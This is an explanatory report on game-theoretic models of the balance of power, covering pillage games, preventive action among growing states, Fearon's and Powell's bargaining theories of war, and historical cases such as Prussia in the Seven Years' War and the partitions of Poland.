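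Horowitz's guarantee depends on whether a rescuer would really work for nothing. State 1 has some reason to, because states 2 and 3 could combine against it next, and it would then want free help itself. But this reason disappears if it can first collect 30 units in return for its help, since nobody can take resources from a state that holds exactly half. The guarantee is therefore most believable where other states can interrupt such a transfer, as they can in Wagner's model.

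Horowitz lists several things that can make the mechanism fail:

- uncertainty, when it is combined with a taste for risk
- an aversion to conflict
- technology that favours the attacker
- economic growth
- technological and political obstacles to changing alliances

Most of these factors are common in real systems, so the guarantee describes an ideal case, and Horowitz argues that tests of balance-of-power theory should try to measure how much each factor matters. Aversion to conflict is a surprising item, because people usually think of it as a virtue. But a government that hates war may stay out of the coalition meant to prevent an attack, and an aggressor that expects this will not be deterred. In Horowitz's ideal case, holdings and peace are both secure only because states believe that all the others are ready to fight.

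### Which divisions of wealth last

Economists have reached a different answer by starting from individuals in a world without property rights. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) models Hobbesian anarchy as a "pillage game", in which any coalition can rob any less powerful coalition with certainty and at no cost. In one version, a coalition's power is the total wealth of its members.

This is very close to Niou and Ordeshook's model, but it treats bystanders differently. Only states that would gain or lose from a robbery take sides, and the rest stay neutral. In (150, 100, 50), state 2 can therefore rob state 3 and produce (150, 150, 0), since it has 100 units to state 3's 50 and state 1 has no stake.

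*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung 2008) proves that the core of this game contains only divisions in which each player has everything, half or nothing. A player with any other share can either rob the rest or be robbed by them. But the core does not account for what happens after a robbery, so it excludes divisions that players with foresight would never disturb.

To include these, Jordan uses the stable set, an older concept from game theory. A stable set is a collection of divisions such that no coalition can move directly from one division in the set to another, and from every division outside the set, some coalition can move directly to one inside it. When wealth is power, the only stable set consists of all the divisions in which each player's share is zero or a power of one half, such as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8.

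With 300 units and three players, this adds only (150, 75, 75) to the core. Neither of the smaller players can rob the other, because they are equally strong, and neither will help the largest rob the other, because it would be robbed next. With four players, two divisions leave everybody with something: (150, 75, 37.5, 37.5) and (75, 75, 75, 75).

The division into four equal parts is the more interesting of these because no player in it has close to half. In Niou and Ordeshook's model it would not last, since three of the states could take 30 units from the fourth and hold (85, 85, 85, 45). In Jordan's game, those three would know that their gains were temporary. A division that lasts can raise a player above 75 only by giving it 150 or more, so at most two players can gain in the end, and if two do, the other two must lose everything. The two losers start with 150 units between them, exactly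 as many as the two gainers, so they can hold out if they foresee this. One player cannot reach 150 alone either, because its victims would have at least as much wealth as it does.

The two models thus differ over whether attackers care about the next bargain or about where the bargaining will end. Jordan's earlier article, *Majority rule with dollar voting* (2001), shows that the treatment of bystanders is a separate matter. In that article, a coalition needs more than half of all wealth, as in Niou and Ordeshook's model. Jordan finds that (150, 100, 50) does last under this rule, along with every other division that gives one player half, but so does equal division among two, four, eight or any other power of two players. Even under majority rule, then, a distribution can last without any state holding exactly half.

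Jordan's balances are no more robust than Niou and Ordeshook's, and some are less robust. Every stable set in a pillage game contains only finitely many divisions, so almost any small shock will move the players out of it. If (150, 75, 75) shifts to (150, 76, 74), the player with 76 can take everything from the player with 74, while the richest player does not intervene. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the same shift would have no effect, because one state would still have exactly half.

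Distance can also weaken the defence. Jung places the players in regions and lets them combine their power only where they meet. If they don't look ahead, this changes which divisions of wealth last, and with four players and two regions there is no stable set. If they can forecast one another's moves, the lasting divisions are the same as without regions, because victims who see an attack coming can gather first. Warning time may therefore matter as much as numbers for the states that hold the other half and have to hold back a near-predominant state.

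This result does not determine whether there will be fighting. "Pillage" in these games uses up no resources. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, think this fits best when everybody knows who would win. They note that merchant ships surrender to pirates instead of fighting them.

A lasting division may also be wasteful. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) adds production to the model and finds that the balance of power is "typically too delicate" to support every efficient allocation. Some divisions that would make the best use of resources therefore cannot last. This problem is separate from owners' reluctance to invest in what others may take.

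The special role of one half depends on how strength is measured. When wealth is power, a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' holdings. Rowat and Kerber also consider a rule under which each actor's strength is the square root of its wealth, so each addition to wealth adds less strength than the last. With three actors, (200, 50, 50) then replaces (150, 75, 75). The two small actors together are exactly as strong as the large one, although it has twice their combined wealth. On the simpler measure, it would be predominant and could absorb them both. A government that knows exactly what its rivals own could therefore still misjudge the point at which one of them becomes too strong to stop.

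## Four growing states: attacking one to keep others safe

In the models so far, a state can gain resources only if another state loses them. Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *Preventive War and the Balance of Power*, also let states grow. They keep the earlier assumptions about coalitions and survival but add a second period. In the first period, each state divides its resources between defence and investment, and investment gives it more resources in the second. A state that is safe in the first period may therefore later face a rival that nobody can stop. If it foresees this, it may have to act against another state even though it wants only to survive.

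### Investing without losing protection

If a state keeps a unit for defence, it still has one unit in the second period. If it invests the unit, it gets back that unit and *w* new ones, but the unit cannot defend the state in the meantime. The growth factor *w* is the same for every state.

Suppose four states hold 120, 80, 60 and 40 units of resources. Without growth, all four are essential, so all can survive. With growth, the first-period equilibrium is for each state to keep 40 units for defence and invest the rest.

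None of the states would keep fewer than 40 units under arms. If one kept only 30, any two of the others would have 80 of the 150 units under arms and could win without its help, so it would no longer be essential. If all four kept 30, state 1 could put its full 120 units under arms and overpower the other three, which would have 90 between them. When each keeps 40, the other three have 120 and can just match state 1. A state that kept more than 40 would give up growth for protection it did not need.

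State 1 can therefore invest 80 units, state 2 can invest 40 and state 3 can invest 20, while state 4 has nothing left. If *w* is 4, state 1 will have its original 120 units plus 4 × 80 new ones, or 440. The four states will hold (440, 240, 140, 40). State 1 will then have more than half of the 860 total units and can absorb all the others.

| Growth factor *w* | Second-period holdings | Half of total | Position of state 1 |
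|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (280, 160, 100, 40) | 290 | Below half, and all four states are essential |
| 3 | (360, 200, 120, 40) | 360 | Exactly half |
| 4 | (440, 240, 140, 40) | 430 | Predominant |

In general, state 1 ends up with 120 + 80*w* units and the other three together with 180 + 60*w*. State 1 becomes predominant if *w* is above 3, which means that an investment more than quadruples between the two periods. At a return of 4 per cent a year, that would take a little over 35 years.

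State 1 can pull ahead of its rivals without a better economy because every state needs the same 40 units for defence. That is a third of state 1's resources, half of state 2's and all of state 4's. Staying safe therefore uses up a larger share of a weaker state's resources, which makes the distribution more unequal even though no state has taken anything from another.

### Acting against the strongest or the weakest

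States 2, 3 and 4 can see what will happen if *w* is 4, and in the first period they are still strong enough to prevent it, with 180 units between them to state 1's 120. Niou and Ordeshook's first solution is for these three to act against state 1 before its investment produces a return.

It would be enough for each of them to take one unit from state 1, leaving holdings of (117, 81, 61, 41). If every state then kept 41 units for defence and invested the rest, state 1 would have 421 of the 844 units in the second period, one less than half. The three could also insist that state 1 invest 75 units instead of 80, which would leave it with 420 units, as many as its rivals combined. In practice, a coalition that could take three units from state 1 would probably take more, both for the gain and as a margin against error.

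All four states survive this kind of action, but state 1 loses resources or growth even though it has threatened nobody. Its neighbours might also have to act again before long, because a real state with just under half of all resources would keep growing after the second period, where the model ends.

Alternatively, states 1, 2 and 3 can eliminate state 4, the only state that cannot grow. State 1 has reason to prefer this, since it would otherwise be the target. The second-period holdings are then (520, 340, 320). (The paper's text prints one of these figures as 420, which leads to the same conclusion.) State 1 has less than half of the total of 1,180, so states 2 and 3 together can defeat it. Eliminating state 4 therefore makes state 1's growth safe for the others, and all three survivors are essential.

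Giving state 4's 40 units to states 2 and 3 would not by itself prevent state 1 from becoming predominant. If they split the units evenly, the distribution would be (120, 100, 80). If all three survivors then kept 80 units for defence, state 1 would have 280 of 540 units in the second period and would be predominant. To reach (520, 340, 320) from the same split, the survivors could keep only 20, 40 and 20 units for defence and would have to invest the rest. States 2 and 3 would then have 60 units ready in the first period, while state 1 could arm with as many as 120. This solution therefore seems to require states 2 and 3 to trust state 1 for a while, which is difficult under anarchy.

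Acting against state 1 achieves system stability for all four states but not resource stability. Eliminating state 4 achieves neither and protects only the states that carry it out. A historian who looked only at the great powers might still call the result a successful balance, because three of them remain and none dominates.

### A small state that joins an attack

A weak state can also use preventive action to save itself. In another of Niou and Ordeshook's examples, five states hold (60, 60, 60, 30, 30) and *w* is 2. The total is 240, so any two of the large states have exactly half and need a third partner to win. A small state can be that partner, so the small states are essential.

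Growth removes this advantage. If every state keeps 30 units for defence, the large states can invest 30 each and the small ones can invest nothing. The five states then hold (120, 120, 120, 30, 30) in the second period. Any two of the large states have 240 of the 420 units and can win without help. The two small states are no longer essential, and the large states can divide the small states' resources among themselves.

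A threatened small state can escape by joining an attack on another state while its help is still useful. If state 4 helps to eliminate state 5 and takes all 30 of its units, the four remaining states have 60 each. They can then all invest the same amount and grow at the same rate, and state 4 stays essential. The large states would gain nothing from this division, so state 4 may have to give up some of the captured units to get their consent. It could give half of them to state 1 and still be essential. The holdings would then be (75, 60, 60, 45). If each state kept 45 units for defence, the second-period holdings would be (135, 90, 90, 45), and states 2 and 3 would need state 4's help to win.

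State 5 could have made the same offer and attacked state 4 instead. Two weak states with a common danger therefore have a reason to compete for the large states' favour, and in this example the desire to survive is enough to make one attack the other without provocation.

### Nobody can invest when one state holds half

If one state holds exactly half of all resources, the threat of attack stops any state from investing. Suppose three states hold 150, 100 and 50 units. If state 1 invests one unit, it has 149 units ready against the others' 150, and they can defeat it. If state 2 or state 3 invests one unit, state 1 has 150 units against their 149 and can absorb them both.

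All of them would be richer if each side invested 50 units. If *w* is 4, state 1 would have 350 units in the second period and its two rivals would have 350 between them, so the balance would not change. But either side could break the agreement, keep all its 150 units under arms and attack the other side's 100. Because nobody can rule this out, everyone stays fully armed, however large *w* is.

This removes the danger that unequal growth poses to a system in which one state has half the resources, because growth in the 1987 model happens only if states choose to invest. The three states can meet all three goals indefinitely, but only by giving up every chance to grow richer. The result also depends on governments controlling all investment. If farmers and merchants invest without asking whether their state can spare the resources, one economy will eventually outgrow another and the balance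 will fail.

### Preventive action need not be war

Levy, in *Preventive War*, links preventive war to an adverse shift in power between two states. A pre-emptive war responds to an attack that a state expects almost immediately. The elimination of state 4 does not fit the description of preventive war well, because state 4 isn't growing and nobody fears it. The attackers eliminate it because its resources, and the freedom to invest more, will affect the balance among themselves.

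Niou and Ordeshook therefore write of preventive *action* and do not say that it must be war. The term suits their model, in which every state knows who would win a war. If states 2, 3 and 4 demand three units from state 1, it has 120 units against their combined 180, so it has good reason to hand over the three units. State 4 might even accept its own elimination without fighting, since it could not win.

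A promise from state 1 to behave well later would not help the other three states, because nobody could enforce it. They need state 1 to make a concession in the first period that leaves it too weak to break the promise in the second. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, uses the same inability to make binding promises to explain how war can break out between two bargaining states.

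Governments might not settle for a concession. *Preventive war*, a chapter in Niou and Ordeshook's 1989 book with Rose, argues that the expected growth of an adversary can quickly override domestic limits on aggression and the public's wish for peace. It begins with Thucydides, who thought that the growth of Athenian power, and Sparta's fear of it, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, the balance of power normally supports peace, but its logic may call for preventive war when a state grows too large "by natural processes". Recent proposals to threaten strikes on AI projects use similar reasoning.

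States in the model thus have a reason to act early, but the model cannot be used to predict how much violence this will involve. A war fought to take three units from state 1 could easily destroy more than three units on each side. In the model it destroys none, so states have no reason to tolerate even a small risk of predominance to avoid fighting.

### Why do predominant states exist?

Niou and Ordeshook conclude that no state will become predominant. Before a state can predominate, it must pass through a stage at which the others together are at least as strong as it is. The others can see where its growth will lead, and because they rank survival above every gain, they will stop it in time. If it holds exactly half the resources, the threat of attack keeps it from investing.

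They admit that history contradicts this conclusion. Qin, for example, began as one of several Chinese states and came to rule them all. The model's assumptions suggest several ways this can happen.

Rivals may misjudge how fast a state will grow. If states 2, 3 and 4 expect *w* to be 2, they expect state 1 to have 280 of 580 units in the second period. This threatens nobody's survival, so they have no reason to interfere. If *w* turns out to be 4, they discover their mistake only when state 1 has 440 units to their combined 420. A war in the first period to prevent this would have looked like an unprovoked attack.

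Rivals may also see the danger but fail to act together. In the example, if state 2 hesitates, states 3 and 4 have 100 units between them, too few to defeat state 1. Each of the three would like the others to do the fighting, and those far from state 1 may not get their forces there in time. The 1987 examples leave out the losses from fighting and the distances between states, both of which Niou and colleagues added to the theory in 1989.

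The strongest state can also use preventive action. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes the Pax Romana, the long peace under the Roman Empire, to Rome's constant pre-emption of supposed outside threats until none remained. International war in the usual sense then became impossible. Rome's rivals could have used the same policy to prevent its rise, but Rome used it to remove them one at a time, achieving peace at the expense of other states' independence.

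Even perfect information may not prevent war in a growing system. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, model any number of countries that bargain with complete information. Each country's strength varies partly by chance and partly with how much it chooses to consume. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and spreads quickly through the network. Patience can lead to war because a patient government gives more weight to a future in which its rival has become stronger, so it has more reason to fight while it can still win.

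## What peace requires: two bargaining states and systems of two to five

Fighting destroys nothing in Niou and Ordeshook's basic model, so states there have no strong reason to avoid it. Real wars destroy much of what states fight over. That destruction makes war harder to explain, because two governments that foresee it could agree on roughly the result a war would produce and keep what the war would have destroyed.

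Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. He imagines two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player, which is $50 minus the $20 cost. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because agreeing saves the $40 they would together spend on fighting.

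The same reasoning works for territory. Let *p* be state 1's chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two states' costs of war, measured as shares of the territory. State 1 can expect *p* − *c*₁ from a war, and state 2 1 − *p* − *c*₂. Both prefer peace if state 1's share lies between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. If each state has an even chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, both prefer peace at any share for state 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. This assumes the states are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average result. The range is wider if they dislike risk.

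### Why states miss a settlement

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that governments have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both players in the $100 example are sure that they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give them both that much. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each can get a better deal by appearing stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

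Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved, while Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. During 1903 the Japanese government repeatedly offered compromises, which Russia refused. Japan could not have convinced the Russians by announcing that its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

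The other reason is a commitment problem. Both states may prefer a bargain to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. A large advantage from striking first can cause this problem. Suppose costs are still 0.1 each and whichever state attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each state then expects 0.55 from a surprise attack and will not settle for less. Their demands add up to 1.1, more than there is to divide. Both would still be better off at peace than in a war they started simultaneously, but neither can promise not to attack first.

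Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused war by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason that one side was bound to attack, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely shrink the range of workable settlements and so make other problems harder to solve. He considers preventive war more common and explains it as a commitment problem too, because a rising state cannot commit itself to not using its future strength. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to the period before one state develops superintelligence.

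A third possibility is that the states are fighting over something they cannot divide, such as a throne. Fearon thinks this is rare, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible issues are really commitment problems.

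None of this makes it possible to predict particular wars, because states with private information often settle anyway. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why one crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### When power and possessions diverge

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) asks how the risk of war depends on the distribution of power. He uses "stability" to mean a low probability of war, which is peace, not system stability, in this report's terms.

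In his model, two states take turns proposing how to divide territory. The state that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it and make a counteroffer, or attack. While they negotiate, state 1 keeps its existing share *q* and state 2 keeps 1 − *q*. An attack ends the negotiations, and the winner takes all the territory. Both states know *p*, state 1's chance of winning.

State 1 prefers war to the existing division if *p* − *c*₁ is greater than *q*. State 2 prefers war if 1 − *p* − *c*₂ is greater than 1 − *q*, that is, if *p* is less than *q* − *c*₂. At most one state can be dissatisfied in this way, since *p* cannot be both above and below *q*.

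Suppose war costs each state 0.1. If each holds half of the territory (*q* = 0.5), neither gains by war as long as *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If state 1 holds 0.8 of the territory, the safe range for *p* is 0.7 to 0.9. Equal power is then dangerous, because state 2 holds only 0.2 but can expect 0.4 from a war it has an even chance of winning.

Even this need not lead to war if both states know the costs. State 1 can offer to raise state 2's share to 0.4, which is just enough that state 2 would gain nothing by attacking. State 1 then keeps 0.6, while a war would bring it only 0.4 on average. With complete information, the satisfied state always makes such an offer and the states never fight.

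This kind of peace guarantees very little else. If each state holds half of the territory and state 1 is certain to win a war (*p* = 1), state 1 can demand 0.9 of the territory and get it without a battle. State 2 keeps 0.1 only because state 1 would lose as much by fighting for it as it would gain. If state 1 lost nothing by fighting, it could take everything from state 2 without a battle.

War becomes possible when each state is unsure what fighting would cost the other. In Powell's main example, each believes that the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the earlier case, power is equal and state 1 holds 0.8 of the territory. If state 1 concedes nothing, state 2 attacks whenever its cost is below 0.3, so the chance of war is 30 per cent.

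State 1 could reduce this risk by conceding some territory, but in the other 70 per cent of cases it would be giving up territory to a state that would have kept the peace anyway. For each hundredth of the territory it cedes, the chance of war falls by one percentage point. If state 1's cost of war is 0.2, it expects 0.3 from war and has 0.8 at peace, so avoiding war is worth 0.5 to it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.005, but state 1 loses 0.007 on average by making the concession, so it cedes nothing and accepts the 30 per cent risk. If its cost of war is 0.7, the same reduction in risk is worth 0.01, which is more than the 0.007 it loses. State 1 then does best to raise state 2's share from 0.2 to 0.35, which cuts the risk of war to 15 per cent.

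A dissatisfied state in this model never makes a counteroffer. If state 2 rejected an offer and kept negotiating, state 1 would conclude that state 2 was unwilling to fight and would concede nothing more. State 2 therefore either accepts the first offer or attacks.

Averaged over all possible costs to state 1, the probability of war depends only on *d*, the absolute difference between *p* and *q*. It is *d* − *d*² when *d* is at most one half, and one quarter when *d* is greater.

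| State 1's chance of victory (*p*) | Risk of war if state 1 holds 0.5 | Risk of war if state 1 holds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 9% |

The ceiling of one quarter depends on the range of costs that Powell chose. His main result, which is more general, is that the probability of war is zero when the distribution of power matches the division of benefits, as long as states do not enjoy risk. If both states know that war would cost each of them at least 0.1, the probability of war is also zero whenever *p* and *q* differ by no more than 0.1, however uncertain the states are about the exact costs.

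### Opposite claims about power and war

Political scientists have long disagreed about which distribution of power is most peaceful. Some argue that equal power restrains everyone. Others argue that a large imbalance, called a preponderance of power, keeps the peace because the stronger side does not need to fight and the weaker side is afraid to.

Powell points out that when a state loses power, it becomes more likely to accept any particular demand, but its rival also demands more. Each school has emphasised one of these effects. In Powell's model, war is least likely when power is divided in the same way as possessions, so equal power is safest only if possessions are also equal.

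This may help explain why the statistical evidence is so mixed. Some of the studies Powell cites find equality more peaceful, some find preponderance more peaceful, and others find no significant relation. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality went with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Powell suspects that these studies went wrong by leaving out the existing division of benefits. But he has no good way to measure how much each state values that division, so his explanation is hard to test.

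The distribution of power can also have no effect on the risk of war. In an earlier model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, state 1 takes some territory and leaves state 2 to choose between accepting the new division and going to war, so the old division no longer matters. Suppose state 1's cost of war is 0.5 and it is as uncertain about state 2's cost as in Powell's example. Its best demand is 0.25 more than its chance of victory, *p*, which means 0.75 of the territory if *p* is 0.5 and 0.85 if *p* is 0.6. State 2 fights if its cost is below 0.25. The risk of war is 25 per cent in both cases because state 1 increases its demand by as much as its chance of victory rises.

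In *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1994) argues that each of these contradictory claims follows from some plausible set of premises, so which one is correct depends on which premises fit the situation. He identifies the two most important factors as whether a compromise would change the distribution of power and how many states' interests a war would affect. Powell's model leaves out both, since it has only two states, their relative power is fixed, and gaining land does not make a state stronger.

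A change to Powell's example shows how much the first factor matters. Power is equal, state 1 holds 0.8 of the territory, and war costs each side 0.1. Both sides know all this. As before, state 2 demands a share of 0.4. But now the land has military value, and each tenth of the territory that state 1 cedes lowers its chance of victory by 0.06. After it cedes 0.2, its chance falls from 0.5 to 0.38. State 2 can then expect 0.52 from a war, so it demands more. The demands stop only when state 1 is down to 0.3 of the territory. If state 1 expects these demands to follow quickly, it will prefer to fight at the start, when a war is worth 0.4 to it. State 2 might be willing to promise to stop at a share of 0.4, but nobody can make it keep the promise, so the states fight even though neither has any private information.

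In Niou and Ordeshook's models, every concession changes the distribution of power, because resources are both what states want and what they fight with. Because the larger side always wins, power and possessions can also be badly mismatched. A state with 151 units facing one with 149 has barely more than half of the resources but is certain to win a war. If each state's chance of victory equaled its share of the resources, power and possessions would always match, and two risk-neutral states would have no reason to fight over any division.

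### More than two bargainers

Adding a third state can remove the range of settlements that Fearon relies on. In *More dangerous than dyads*, Gallop (2016) finds that war can be an equilibrium among three bargainers even without private information or commitment problems. He argues that the finding that there is always an agreement all states prefer to war is an artefact of studying states in pairs.

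A simple example, much cruder than a full bargaining model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that three states divide 300 units, that any two of them are sure to defeat the third, and that the two victors lose 30 units between them in the war. Each pair can then get 270 units by fighting. A peaceful division would therefore have to give each pair at least 270, or 810 for the three pairs together. But each state belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' holdings add up to only 600, and no division can satisfy every pair.

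This example ignores what the two victors might do to each other afterwards, which is the main concern of Wagner's 1986 model. He describes an international system as a noncooperative game in extensive form, played move by move, in which each state knows what the others have done before it chooses. He tests for system stability by asking whether any equilibrium of the game leads to a state's elimination. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies from which no state wants to depart. It can include wars, so it differs from an equilibrium of power.

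Suppose two states attack a third. The victim can direct its forces against one attacker, which leaves the other free to take the victim's resources. The opposed attacker gains little and can see that its ally may soon be strong enough to absorb all the others, so it has a reason to change sides before the victim disappears. How much the victim keeps depends on how quickly the unopposed attacker can take resources and how long the other states need to redirect their forces.

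Wagner finds that systems of two, three, four or five states can be stable when total resources are constant, so that one state's gain is another's loss. This conflict of interest contributes to stability because a state protects a victim to keep its own ally from gaining too much. States that cared less about one another's gains would have less reason to protect the victim.

For the same reason, a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system *less* stable. Suppose that three states hold 120, 100 and 80 units and that states 1 and 2 want to divide state 3's holdings. They could agree that state 1 will take 30 units and state 2 will take 50, leaving each with 150 and neither able to defeat the other. But if state 1 takes one unit more than it promised, it can absorb state 2. State 2 would therefore be wise to keep state 3 alive unless somebody can enforce the agreement, in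 which case states 1 and 2 will eliminate state 3.

Commitment problems can thus undermine peace but help a weak state survive. Two states may fight because neither can trust the other to keep a settlement, but mistrust among a weak state's enemies may keep them from dividing it. Wagner suggests that the American and Soviet dispute over the division of Germany may be an example of such mistrust between victors.

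Contrary to much of the earlier literature, Wagner also finds that a system of three states is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable. This fits Niou and Ordeshook's theorem on survival, because three states are all essential as long as none holds more than half of all resources, whereas a fourth state can be inessential. For example, the state with 40 is inessential when resources are divided (80, 80, 60, 40).

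Stability does not guarantee peace in Wagner's model, since attacks may change the distribution of resources without eliminating any state. But in each type of system he examines, at least one distribution is both stable and peaceful. Some of these peaceful distributions are more stable than others, and power is unequal in the more stable ones, as in (150, 75, 75), the lasting division from Jordan's pillage game. Wagner distinguishes a bipolar type from a multipolar type, and each has some of the properties that earlier writers attributed to it.

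### Rivals who cannot all be safe

The models so far let any state ally with any other, but in a network model the theorist specifies who is friendly or hostile to whom. In *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, Zhang, Li and Mei (2025) give each country a fixed amount of power, which it divides among attacking its enemies, supporting its friends and holding a reserve. A country's security is the sum of its attacks on its enemies, its reserve and the support it receives, minus its enemies' attacks on it. The country is safe if this total is positive, precarious if it is zero and in danger if it is negative.

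Each country cares first about not being in danger. After that, it wants as many friends as possible to be out of danger and as many enemies as possible to be less than safe. Countries may sacrifice some friends if they gain more elsewhere, unlike in an earlier version of the game by Li and Morse.

If at least three countries are all hostile to one another, they cannot all be safe in equilibrium, however they divide power. Suppose that three countries have 100 units each and keep everything in reserve, so that all of them are safe. Country 1 can send its 100 units against country 2, which brings country 2's result down to zero and leaves it less than safe. Country 1 loses no security by doing this, because a unit it uses to attack counts as much towards its own safety as a unit in reserve, so the peaceful arrangement does not last.

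The outcome depends on whether one country is stronger than all the others combined. With powers of 160, 80 and 60, country 1 can match both rivals and have 20 units left. In every equilibrium, it is the only safe country. With powers of 120, 100 and 80, there is an equilibrium in which no country is safe. Countries 1 and 2 each direct 70 units at the other, countries 1 and 3 each direct 50, and countries 2 and 3 each direct 30. This uses all their power and leaves every country precarious.

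A country with exactly half of all power is no better off. With holdings of 150, 100 and 50, the largest country can direct 100 units at one rival and 50 at the other, and each rival can direct the same amount back. All three are precarious, although in Niou and Ordeshook's model no country could change these holdings. The two models are consistent because a precarious country is not in danger. Every country in a system can therefore survive without any of them having a margin of safety.

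The impossibility result depends heavily on what Zhang and colleagues assume about motives. In their model, countries gain from an enemy's insecurity even when it doesn't help them survive, and power used to attack protects a country just as well as power held in reserve. Countries that wanted only to survive could keep all their power in reserve, and all would be safe. The result therefore applies best to actors whose hostility goes beyond self-defence, or whose weapons work equally well for attack and defence.

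Zhang and colleagues also test the game on historical data. Using estimates of national power and data on relations during the Second World War, they predict with over 70 per cent accuracy in each year whether countries were safe. Their measure of a country's chance of survival also predicts later economic growth between 1955 and 2002 with an average accuracy above 80 per cent. These tests support the idea that power and relationships together affect security. They do not test the claim about universal hostility, since countries in the Second World War had allies.

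In a second version of the game, safe countries gain power over time and countries in danger lose it. Zhang and colleagues simulate this version while holding the overall amount of conflict constant. They find that average power is higher, and inequality lower, when the network is closer to structural balance, in which friends of friends and enemies of enemies tend to be friends.

The distribution of power and the relationships between countries may still not determine which countries survive. Zhang and colleagues give an example of six countries with powers of 10, 20, 27, 15, 17 and 20, with some pairs friendly and others hostile. In one equilibrium, no country is in danger. In another, with the same powers and relationships, the country with a power of 17 and one of the two with a power of 20 are in danger, and no country can do better by changing only its own strategy.

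## Europe and China's Warring States: frequent war with opposite endings

The states of modern Europe and those of ancient China fought one another for centuries with no authority above them. Europe still had six great powers in 1914, but in China the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui compares the two systems because they developed similarly before they diverged. Both had sovereign territorial states, shifting alliances, frequent war and resistance to states that tried to dominate the rest.

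### Europe's wars from 1700 to 1913

Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reprints Levy's list of the wars that great powers have fought since 1495, with estimates of battle deaths. Thirty-nine of these wars began between 1700 and 1913, and 15 of them had great powers on both sides. Those 15 wars killed about 5.8 million of the great powers' soldiers. The War of the Spanish Succession, the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars account for about 70 per cent of those deaths.

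Great powers fought each other far more often in the eighteenth century than in the nineteenth. At least two of them were at war with each other in 66 of the 100 years from 1700 to 1799, but in only eight of the 98 years from 1816 to 1913. *The Past and Future of War* puts the great powers at war for 71 per cent of the eighteenth century and 29 per cent of the years from 1815 to 1914. Its figures are probably higher because they include wars against weaker states. Levy finds that over five centuries, wars between great powers became rarer but more serious in every respect except duration.

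Europe had six great powers in 1700 and six in 1914, but only France, Britain and Austria were among them in both years. The Netherlands lost its rank in 1713, Sweden in 1721 and Spain in 1808, while Russia, Prussia (later Germany) and Italy became great powers. The three that lost their rank still existed as states in 1914. France annexed the Netherlands in 1810, but it regained its independence a few years later when Napoleon's empire collapsed.

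### Prussia in the Seven Years' War

Prussia nearly lost its place among the great powers soon after gaining it. Frederick II seized the rich province of Silesia from Austria in 1740. In 1756 he invaded Saxony because he expected Austria and Russia to attack him, and he soon faced Austria, Russia, France, Sweden and much of the Holy Roman Empire. Austria wanted Silesia back and hoped to reduce Prussia to a minor state. Frederick's only strong ally was Britain, which paid him a subsidy and financed an army in western Germany that held off the French.

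By the end of 1761, Frederick was running out of men and money, and Britain was losing interest in paying him. Then the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick, made peace with him and returned the territory that Russia had occupied. Austria could not win without Russia, and the peace of 1763 left Silesia in Prussian hands. The great powers suffered 992,000 battle deaths in the war, which hardly changed the borders of central Europe.

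Balance-of-power theory explains part of this outcome. Britain supported Prussia because the Prussian army kept France busy, so the weaker side had something to offer a partner. The theory explains Russia's change of policy less well. In Wagner's model, an attacker changes sides because it fears that its ally will gain too much, but Peter seems to have changed sides largely because he liked Prussia's king. Van Belle's simulation linked changes of regime to lower chances of survival, but Peter's accession may have saved a great power.

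### The partitions of Poland

Prussia soon took part in dividing up Poland, a weaker neighbour. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared that it would gain too much. Frederick promoted a plan for all three powers to take land from Poland instead. In the partition of 1772, Russia took the most land and Austria the most people. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it joined East Prussia to the rest of the kingdom. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795, after a Polish uprising, the three powers divided what was left.

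Gulick calls this practice reciprocal compensation. It appeals to great powers because a state has less reason to fight over a rival's gain if it can make a matching one. In the earlier example of four actors with 100, 90, 80 and 30 units, the weakest was inessential. If the three great powers each take 10 of its units, they hold 110, 100 and 90, and all three are still essential.

The three powers would also be safe from elimination if the strongest took all 30 units, because it would then hold 130 of the 300, still less than half. Survival therefore did not require even shares. Statesmen who insisted on them were trying to preserve the great powers' relative strength, a limited form of resource stability that excluded Poland.

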